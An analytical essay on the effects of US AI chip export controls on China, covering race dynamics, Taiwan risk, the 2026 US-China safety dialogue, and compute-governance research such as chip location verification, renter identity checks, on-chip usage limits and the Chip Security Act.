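Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and their government did not stop them. The controls very probably helped change the government's position, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies went on buying large numbers of H20s until 2025. By 2026 Huawei could offer a partial substitute, which made it easier to refuse American chips. Chhabra traced Beijing's distrust to the earlier sanctions on Huawei and ZTE, but the 2022 rule showed that Washington was willing to cut off a whole country rather than single companies.

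China's push for self-reliance is a better argument against having imposed the controls than for lifting them now. Baums himself thought in 2024 that China would keep replacing Western technology even if the United States reversed course, and the H200 episode supports this view. The effect on an AI race depends on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. Huawei will probably remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, so if those systems arrive before then, a stronger Chinese chip industry will come too late to make much difference. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the United States may face a rival it can no longer slow down.

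### Did Washington act too early?

Some critics accepted that the United States might one day have to cut China off, but thought it had done so too soon. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, argued in *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (Foreign Policy, 2023) that the power to deny China advanced chips was growing exponentially in value, so the United States should keep China dependent and save that power for when it was needed. A few months later, he proposed in TIME that the United States keep selling chips to Chinese commercial companies but refuse sales for military uses or human rights abuses. Khan and Flynn had recommended something similar three years earlier.

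Rasser and Wolf had already answered a version of this argument in December 2022. They accepted that the compute needed for a model's final training run had been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, a ban imposed forty months later would affect training runs sixteen times as large. But they doubted that the United States would gain that much leverage by waiting. Officials would struggle to pick the right moment, since China was hiding more of its progress and joint research was declining. Chinese developers might also need fewer imported chips by then, because researchers everywhere were looking for methods that used less compute and Chinese companies could freely rent computers abroad.

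The second prediction has held up well, since Chinese developers have trained models efficiently and rented a lot of foreign compute. But if chips become less of a constraint every year, the United States loses little by banning exports early and also gains less than supporters of the controls hoped.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the controls, used the same exponential growth to argue for acting early. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast debate with Mallaby, he said the controls become more punishing as frontier models require more chips. He added that a cutoff takes a few years to have its full effect, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. A threat to cut China off later would therefore have been weaker and slower to take effect than Scharre assumed.

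The growth in compute is a partial answer to McGuire. If the compute used in the biggest training runs doubles every ten months, a stock of chips large enough for today's biggest run would supply only a sixteenth of the compute for the biggest run forty months later. China could still have used the stock for smaller models and for serving customers, and it would have had more time to learn from the newest chips. Neither side has shown which date would have been best for imposing the controls. That depends on when AI becomes dangerous, which neither side could know.

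The controls also gave Washington something new to offer, since it could promise to lift them. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 for their governments' first official talks on AI. According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get the controls lifted. The United States refused to trade chips for safety commitments, and Singer thinks it was right to refuse and should do so again.

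The offer has probably lost value since then. A government that turns away H200s is unlikely to make large concessions on safety to get them. It might still make some concessions for lithography machines, which Chinese companies cannot yet replace, but American officials would be most reluctant to sell those. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment published by Wired-Gov, adds that restrictions on chips and hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

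In 2026, a member of the effective altruism community argued that any pause would have to set the same ceiling for both countries because China would not accept second place for good, a point Salib also makes. They reasoned that more successful controls would leave Americans with a larger lead to give up, making it harder to win support for the deal in Washington. They suggested that this might be why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

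This works against the hope that China would agree to a pause if it were losing, though both effects may be real. A longer lead gives the side that is behind more reason to want a pause and the side that is ahead less reason to want one.

### The risk of war over Taiwan

An effective altruist who summarised the rule for the community in October 2022 was unsure whether it made war more likely. They called the evidence on whether trade prevents war surprisingly mixed. If two countries stop depending on each other for important goods, each has less to lose from a war, which might make one more likely. But if war is most likely when one power overtakes another, a policy that delays China's rise could also delay the danger. Another was sure the controls raised the risk, seeing them as preparation for a possible war, and thought it would probably be better to lose Taiwan than to raise the chance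 of nuclear war by even 0.1%.

Taiwan is central to these fears because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips there. Dodwell argued in *US-China tech war* (2023) that this dominance made the island vulnerable and that American efforts to contain China's technology would put it at greater risk. In The Cairo Review in 2025, Paul Triolo wrote that leaders in Beijing might act against the island, when they would otherwise have left it alone, if they believed American companies were close to AGI and were using chips from Taiwan to get there. He also thought either government might consider a cyberattack or a military strike on the other's data centres if it feared its rival was about to gain a permanent lead.

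Triolo's scenario requires Chinese leaders to believe that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. The official documents that Transformer examined compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies that many countries can use at once. Triolo thought officials in Beijing knew of this belief in America but had not worked out its implications. The scenario also rests on America's dependence on TSMC, which would have existed without the controls.

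The controls reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies used to have their best AI chips made there, and now they legally cannot. If fighting destroyed TSMC's fabs, the United States would lose its main source of AI chips, while China has already lost most of its access to them. But a war would still be very expensive for Chinese industry, because China also imports many other kinds of chips. TIME reported in 2023 that China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year, most of which the controls did not cover.

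Some supporters thought the controls could make a Chinese attack on Taiwan less likely. A 2023 Hoover Institution report recommended further measures beyond the October 2022 controls to keep the United States and its allies from depending on Chinese chips. If these measures succeeded, Chinese leaders would have less power to coerce other countries and might be less confident of surviving the economic shock of an attack.

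A critic in the effective altruism community worried instead that the controls would weaken deterrence in general. Governments usually reserve such severe trade restrictions for pariah states like Russia, and the fear of becoming one discourages countries from starting wars. The critic argued that the United States had reduced this incentive by restricting trade with China, which had not attacked anyone. The effect is probably small, because China still has most of its foreign trade to lose.

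China has not attacked Taiwan since 2022, but this is weak evidence about whether the controls raise the risk of war, because most people would have expected peace over those four years anyway. Of the objections to the controls, the risk of war has the highest stakes and the least evidence for or against it.

### Retaliation and safety talks

China has used export controls of its own. Triolo reported that by May 2025 China's retaliation included bans on critical minerals and rare earth elements, which had stopped production at some carmakers. He expected that Western countries would have to build new supply chains for these materials, much as China was doing for chips.

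In October 2026 Beijing went further and published draft controls on AI itself. According to an AsiaOne report that month, the draft listed 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. China's commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft looks like a copy of American policy, and Chinese officials might have taken longer to write it without the American example.

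It may nonetheless ease safety strategists' worries about the misuse of open-weight models. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw in the draft a possible shift away from Beijing's support for such models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back or keep users from removing the safeguards. If China stopped its companies from publishing their most capable models, fewer criminals and terrorists would be able to get them, even if the government's aim was to hurt a rival.

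Triolo argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked an international system for AI safety and would keep doing so. Some evidence at the time supported this. The Geneva talks had produced little, and the United States had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to attend international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company attended a 2025 meeting on safety research in Singapore, though Chinese academics did.

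Events in 2026 suggest his prediction was too gloomy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. According to Brookings, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls were not a major topic at that summit. In September, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in talks that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then agreed to set up a formal dialogue, with a line for reporting AI safety incidents to each other.

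The White House called the U.S.-China dialogue on AI the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The safety talks faced a harder test at the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. A scandal at Nvidia had led members of Congress from both parties to demand tighter controls, and BIS had filed its rule on rented chips three days before the summit. Some commentators expected the talks to collapse, but they survived, as MacCarthy had predicted. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the presidents had agreed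 to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI.

Disputes over AI chips remained unresolved when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new American restrictions would test the improvement in relations. At the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump was less willing than Xi to accept limits, for reasons unrelated to China's anger over chips.

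The controls clearly did some harm to the talks in 2024, when they took up the Chinese delegation's attention. The revival in 2026 more likely came from fear of what the newest models can do than from Trump's decision to allow H200 sales five months before the Beijing summit. China was refusing the chips at the time, and the talks then continued while Washington tightened other controls. Singer pointed to models that had found software flaws experts had missed for decades, and to growing Chinese work on safety, including tests for extreme risks at the Shanghai AI Lab.

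None of the agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or which models it may train. The controls have not prevented officials from talking, but they may still prevent a deal that requires each side to trust the other.

### Mallaby's reversal

In late 2022 Mallaby already believed that the controls amounted to economic warfare and that the United States was in a "de facto Cold War" with China. He saw no room for negotiation. In January 2023 he supported the controls in *The Washington Post* because he thought they might stop China from getting frontier AI and give the United States a large lead. In spring 2026 he wrote in *The New York Times* that the controls had failed.

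That May, he told The Wire China that he had changed his mind because Chinese models were only about six months behind, so the controls had not kept China from building powerful AI. He had also become more worried that criminals and terrorists could use open-weight Chinese models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argued that the United States could not control those models without China's help, and in the podcast debate he told McGuire that treating China as the enemy had made that help much harder to get.

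Mallaby had also spent eight days in China promoting his book on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In about thirty conversations, he found that people brought up AI safety before he did. Friends who had worked in the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite.

These conversations are weak evidence about Chinese policy. Mallaby admitted that his sample was small, and it came from the audience for a book about a man well known for worrying about AI. The book's translator also warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but speeding up. Still, the conversations show that some influential people in Chinese AI take the risks seriously, and Singer's account of Chinese safety research supports this.

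In arguing that the controls failed, he also doesn't account for how large the gap would have been without them. Although he calls them a failure, he would not give them up unilaterally. He would only consider loosening them as part of a deal under which both governments reviewed powerful models before release and kept their weights private.

McGuire told him that the Biden team had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea. The team thought joint management was far riskier than a large American advantage, and did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. McGuire believes Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War.

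McGuire still thought that narrow cooperation on safety was possible without giving China any chips. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on locks for nuclear weapons because both wanted to keep thieves and rogue officers from using them. The 2026 talks have so far fit this view fairly well. A deal to slow down AI would require much more of each country than cooperating on locks did, because each would have to give up something it wants.

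### The race inside the United States

Whether the controls pass the break-even test depends mainly on how much American developers use their lead for safety work. Nobody can observe how much of it they would have used this way without the controls. But the belief in a race with China was already strong before October 2022, and American companies had their own reasons to promote it.

Transformer traces the belief to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

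Companies have used the same argument against safety laws. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents of the chip controls also describe a race. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the United States would win by getting the world, including China, to use American technology.

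If fear of China has made American developers less careful, most of that effect would probably have occurred without the controls. The officials who wrote them already believed in the competition, so the controls were partly a result of the race and possibly also a cause. The controls may have made that belief more respectable. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get almost anything done by attaching the word "China" to it, and the controls were a prominent example of a policy justified that way.

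In November 2024 a congressional commission proposed a project modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI at least as capable as humans. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024) shared the news on a forum for effective altruists, where it started an argument about the community's own responsibility. Karthik Tadepalli wrote that export controls are enough to start an arms race. He called them a declaration of hostility that pushes two countries to separate their economies, after which each has less to lose and more to gain from racing. He also thought the controls were hard to justify unless one believed a race was coming anyway, and concluded that the AI policy people who supported them found an arms race acceptable.

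Tadepalli's first claim is too strong, because there was little evidence of a Chinese state race to AGI two years after the controls began, and still little in 2026. His second claim accurately describes many supporters of the controls. Amodei wants to win the race with time to spare, and McGuire believes any increase in the American lead is worth having.

Some effective altruists regretted their community's part in these events. A commenter called sapphire, responding to the proposal for an AGI project, wrote of having cried all day and said that effective altruists had been careless and self-important. The comment did not mention chip controls. Another commenter, MichaelDickens, also thought the commission's recommendations were very bad but did not feel that he had contributed to them.

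Oliver Habryka wrote that he had thought at the time that the work on the controls was bad and likely to make arms-race dynamics worse, and that he still thought so. However, his opinion of effective altruists' AI policy work in general had changed. Watching the community celebrate the export controls as a great success helped convince him that its future policy work would probably do more harm than good, although the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, influenced him more.

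## How did the controls change compute governance research?

The October 2022 rule gave compute governance researchers a real policy to study, and many of its gaps became their research topics. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues could only ask whether anyone might monitor the world's computing hardware. By 2026 smugglers were taking banned chips into China, Chinese companies were renting chips abroad, and officials had few ways to detect either. Much of the research now concerns how to find out where a chip is, who is using it and what it is computing.

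Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, pointed out that export controls do not give officials the abilities the controls depend on: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and stopping restricted customers from renting an equivalent. Ansari surveyed 20 mechanisms that might help and rated how close each was to working. The ones that would help most with a safety agreement between countries were the least developed.

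### Locating chips

Smugglers usually start with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others contain 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

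IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* described timing a chip's replies to a message as the most promising way to locate it. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which identifies it. GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and are easy to fake.

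No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and receives a reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

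A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. A chip's owner can easily make it look farther away by adding delay, but cannot remove delay to make it look nearer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine close to the server answer in its name. This would be difficult, but Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

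Voltgrid News also reports a CSET estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip that is legally in Malaysia passes every location check even if a Chinese company is renting it.

Nvidia could probably add location verification to chips it has already sold. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware (built-in software). Cost is a weak objection, although estimates differ. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year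 each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 600 H100s at $20,000 each.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, but it gave no date for the requirement. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, less than 2% of the six million AI chips that Somala and Bye expected Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News reports that the tool can check a chip's signed reports about itself only on Nvidia's newer generations, although researchers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on the older H100.

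### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. The original bill gave companies 180 days to comply.

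A House committee approved a looser version in March 2026. Its text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and a choice of mechanisms, including timing signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal background, objected that periodic inspections need not be random, and that a company expecting inspectors can move its illegal chips before they arrive. This is a good objection, though the Commerce Department could meet it by ordering surprise inspections.

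Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia had privately told him the opposite, and that its representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own tool support Foster's version.

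Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports on 3 December 2026, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but had not yet done so.

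The act would not have stopped every large leak, because tracking works best against smugglers of American-designed chips. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Huawei would have had no reason to let American servers locate chips it had ordered for itself.

### Checking who rents a chip

The October 2022 rule left a gap for rented chips, which researchers proposed to close with identity checks like those banks make on new customers. A cloud provider would find out who a customer is, who ultimately owns the company and what it wants the chips for. The provider would then track how many chips the customer uses and for how long. According to Ansari, Egan and Heim suggested that providers set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to look at the customer's code or data, because they already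 record chip use for billing.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives an idea of the amounts a provider would look for. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, reaching the threshold takes about seven million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. A provider can hardly overlook a customer of that size. But if the developer splits the work equally between ten providers, each sees only a tenth of it. To notice, the providers would have to share their records and recognise that ten apparently separate customers were the same company.

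A provider can also guess what kind of work a customer is doing from the chips' power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that automated classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If training jobs are rare, though, many of the alarms will be false. Suppose 50 jobs in 1,000 are AI training, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of the training jobs and 95% of the others. It will flag 47 or 48 training jobs and about as many of the other 950, so about half of its alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well this method works when customers disguise their jobs.

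President Biden's executive order of October 2023 showed that governments could write such checks into rules. It told American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained large models. It also set a reporting threshold for clusters with fast connections at 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H200s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies at about 760 H200s, a threshold more than a hundred times lower, though it triggers a licence requirement rather than a report.

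Identity checks work only for companies that rent computing power. They miss data centres that Chinese companies own and customers who move to providers in countries without such rules. They also burden honest customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", but he planned to adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped his customers get approval. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* had warned that overly broad limits on cloud access could also harm AI research at American universities.

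### Mechanisms built into chips

Location and identity do not show what a chip is being used for. In 2023 BIS asked the public for technical solutions that would limit the use of advanced chips to train powerful AI models. Ansari describes one proposal connected with the request, in which chips could exchange data quickly within a fixed group, or pod, but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside it. The figure for an A100 is 600 gigabytes per second. A customer could run a finished model within a pod but would struggle to train a very large model across many pods.

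The idea assumes that large training runs need fast connections between all their chips, which is becoming less true. Ansari notes that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a chip designed today has to be effective against the training methods used several years from now. Nobody has worked out which speed limit would stop the largest training runs while allowing other scientific computing.

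A second type of mechanism would count a chip's operations and stop it at a limit. James Petrie, a compute security researcher, designed small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs to work. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip runs, and the owner needs a signed digital licence to refill it. If the allowance runs out, the block switches off its circuit and the chip stops working. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

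Scattering the blocks forces an attacker to defeat many of them, but each one is physically exposed. Another design puts a single supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, which is easier to protect but gives the attacker one target. The cheapest option is to adapt the fault-finding counters already in Nvidia's chips, but Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with. The first two designs have no working prototype.

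Counting how much a chip computed doesn't show what it computed. To provide that evidence, a developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them and check that it produces the later copy. This can establish that a declared training run happened as the developer described. But the developer could also have trained another model on chips the inspector didn't know about, so this method has to be combined with a reliable count of all the chips.

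Chips can also produce signed reports about the software they are running. The H100 has a trusted execution environment for this, a protected area that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. According to Ansari, this environment did not yet work across many chips at once, while a large training run uses thousands. Researchers repeatedly broke into SGX, Intel's earlier protected area.

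Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, they would have been in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. The four years for deployment seem reasonable, because if world compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, everything installed before the new chips go on sale will be less than 3% of the total four years later. But the schedule is much too slow for anyone who, like Amodei, expects the critical period by 2030 at the latest.

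### Denial and inspection

Export controls and safety agreements require different things from these mechanisms. A government can deny chips to a rival without the rival's consent, and then mainly needs to know where the chips are. An agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would require each government to let the other check how its chips are used. The controls have drawn political attention to locating chips, which is easier than verifying their use and helps only a little with it.

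The Chip Security Act follows this pattern. It would require a security mechanism on chips that companies export or transfer to or within a foreign country. Chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, would not need one. Under a safety agreement, China would most want to inspect those chips.

Some of the work would still be useful to both sides. A Chinese landmark server could time an American chip's replies as well as an American server could, because the speed of light limits how fast a reply can travel, whoever measures it. But China would also have to believe that the secret key was inside the chip and that no one else had a copy, which is hard when an American company installs the keys. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the supervising processor, so that anyone can examine them. Inspectors would still need to take some chips apart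 to check that the factory had followed the design.

Chinese officials have reason to be wary of chip features designed in the United States. After the tracking bill appeared, they questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that the chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer pointed out that timing-based tracking needs neither. The bill also cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, as the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* stressed in response to Nvidia's campaign against the bill.

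But the research includes the features Chinese officials fear. Some proposals would disable a chip when its location cannot be verified, and others would let a government withhold the licence a chip needs to run. A Chinese official who reads them might reasonably suspect that a location check is only the first step towards such controls. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many countries would not let another government have the power to switch off their computers. Requiring several countries to agree before anyone disabled a chip might answer the objection, but researchers have not designed such a system in detail.

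The current licences for H200 sales to China have a similar difficulty. They require the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, but American officials need access inside China to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argued that the policy's success would depend less on how strict its terms were than on whether anyone could audit and enforce them in China, where the United States has little leverage.

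### Two chip supply chains

Sastry and colleagues argued for compute governance in 2024 partly on the grounds that there are few advanced chipmakers. If nearly all AI chips come from a few companies, regulators can require those companies to keep a register of every chip or build verification features into it. The controls have weakened this advantage by sending Chinese customers to Huawei and other domestic designers. An agreement between the US and China would now require Huawei to build the same features into its chips, and each country's inspectors would have to trust the keys of the other country's chip companies.

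The split affects some methods much more than others. The ratings are Ansari's.

| Method | Could it cover Chinese-designed chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Timing signals to locate chips | Only if the Chinese designer adds the feature | Near-term, using software |
| Cloud companies' records and identity checks | Only if Chinese cloud companies take part | Records usable now, identity checks near-term |
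| Counting a chip's operations | Only if the Chinese designer adds the feature | Needs research and development |
| Monitoring power use and heat | Yes, partly from outside China | Usable now for rough detection |
| On-site inspection | Yes, with the Chinese government's consent | Usable now |

Power and heat can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Estimates based on them are also imprecise. Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Huawei campus was about four times their lowest. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips, regardless of who made them. Ansari argues that inspections should aim to make cheating detectable rather than impossible, as international nuclear inspections do.

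Separate supply chains therefore make it harder to verify an agreement through chips, but they matter less if inspectors do the verification. They also mean that a working agreement has to be mutual from the start. If China still depended on American chips, the United States might be tempted to monitor Chinese data centres through Nvidia's hardware and offer nothing in return, which China would be unlikely to accept for long.

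Most of the world's new AI chips still come from companies that American law can reach, because Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the mechanisms are developed and deployed. The controls on chipmaking equipment may prolong the concentration by holding Chinese fabs back.

### Whether to call export controls "AI safety"

In 2026 two writers disagreed about whether people working on export controls should describe them as AI safety. Zilan Qian argued that they should not in "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a post on the Silicon Ranch blog, replied to her. According to the reply, Qian's main claim was that Americans who equate the two damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere.

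Qian described American researchers who shared their export control work with Chinese nationals or assumed that they would support it. She asked why people "so naturally" expected someone from China to help with such research. To a Chinese researcher, the controls are a policy against their country's companies. If an American presents them as part of a common effort to prevent catastrophe, the Chinese researcher may conclude that the rest of the effort is also aimed at China. Qian summed up the difference with the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

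The Silicon Ranch writer accepted most of these observations and traced the Americans' mistake to a faulty argument. The Americans reason that everyone wants to prevent extinction, that the spread of advanced AI makes extinction more likely, and that everyone should therefore support export controls, which limit that spread. The writer agreed that the controls reduce the risk but said the Americans ignored who would still have the technology. The controls create winners and losers, "those with chips and those without", and people who agree that fewer should control powerful AI may still disagree about who those few should be.

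This reply shows that a policy can be political and still make people safer, but it gives little evidence that the controls do. Their effect on safety depends on whether developers use the lead and on how China reacts.

The writer compared the combination of controls and dialogue to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons, in which governments restrict the weapons and cooperate on the safety of civilian reactors. The comparison leaves out an important part of those efforts, a treaty in which most countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. China has signed nothing comparable for AI chips and received no such promise.

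The writer thought that controls and dialogue could coexist in practice because different organisations usually handle them. The US government and the research institute RAND work on controls, for example, while METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers about safety. The official talks of 2026 support this view, since they continued while Washington tightened its rules. Controls and dialogue are harder to separate in verification research, because the same timing method can be used to catch smugglers or check compliance with a treaty, and a Chinese engineer asked to help test it would want to know its purpose.

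The writer also conceded that controls on Chinese frontier models "unnecessarily hamper engagement", because current models seemed well short of dangerous. That judgement looks doubtful after the incidents and advances in hacking of 2026. The writer proposed instead that the US stop selling chips to China altogether but let Chinese companies rent them widely, with monitoring for dangerous work. American cloud companies would then see far more of what Chinese developers were doing than they can when those developers use Huawei's chips at home. The writer expected Beijing to find the offer condescending. The November 2026 rule on rented chips moved American policy in the opposite direction.
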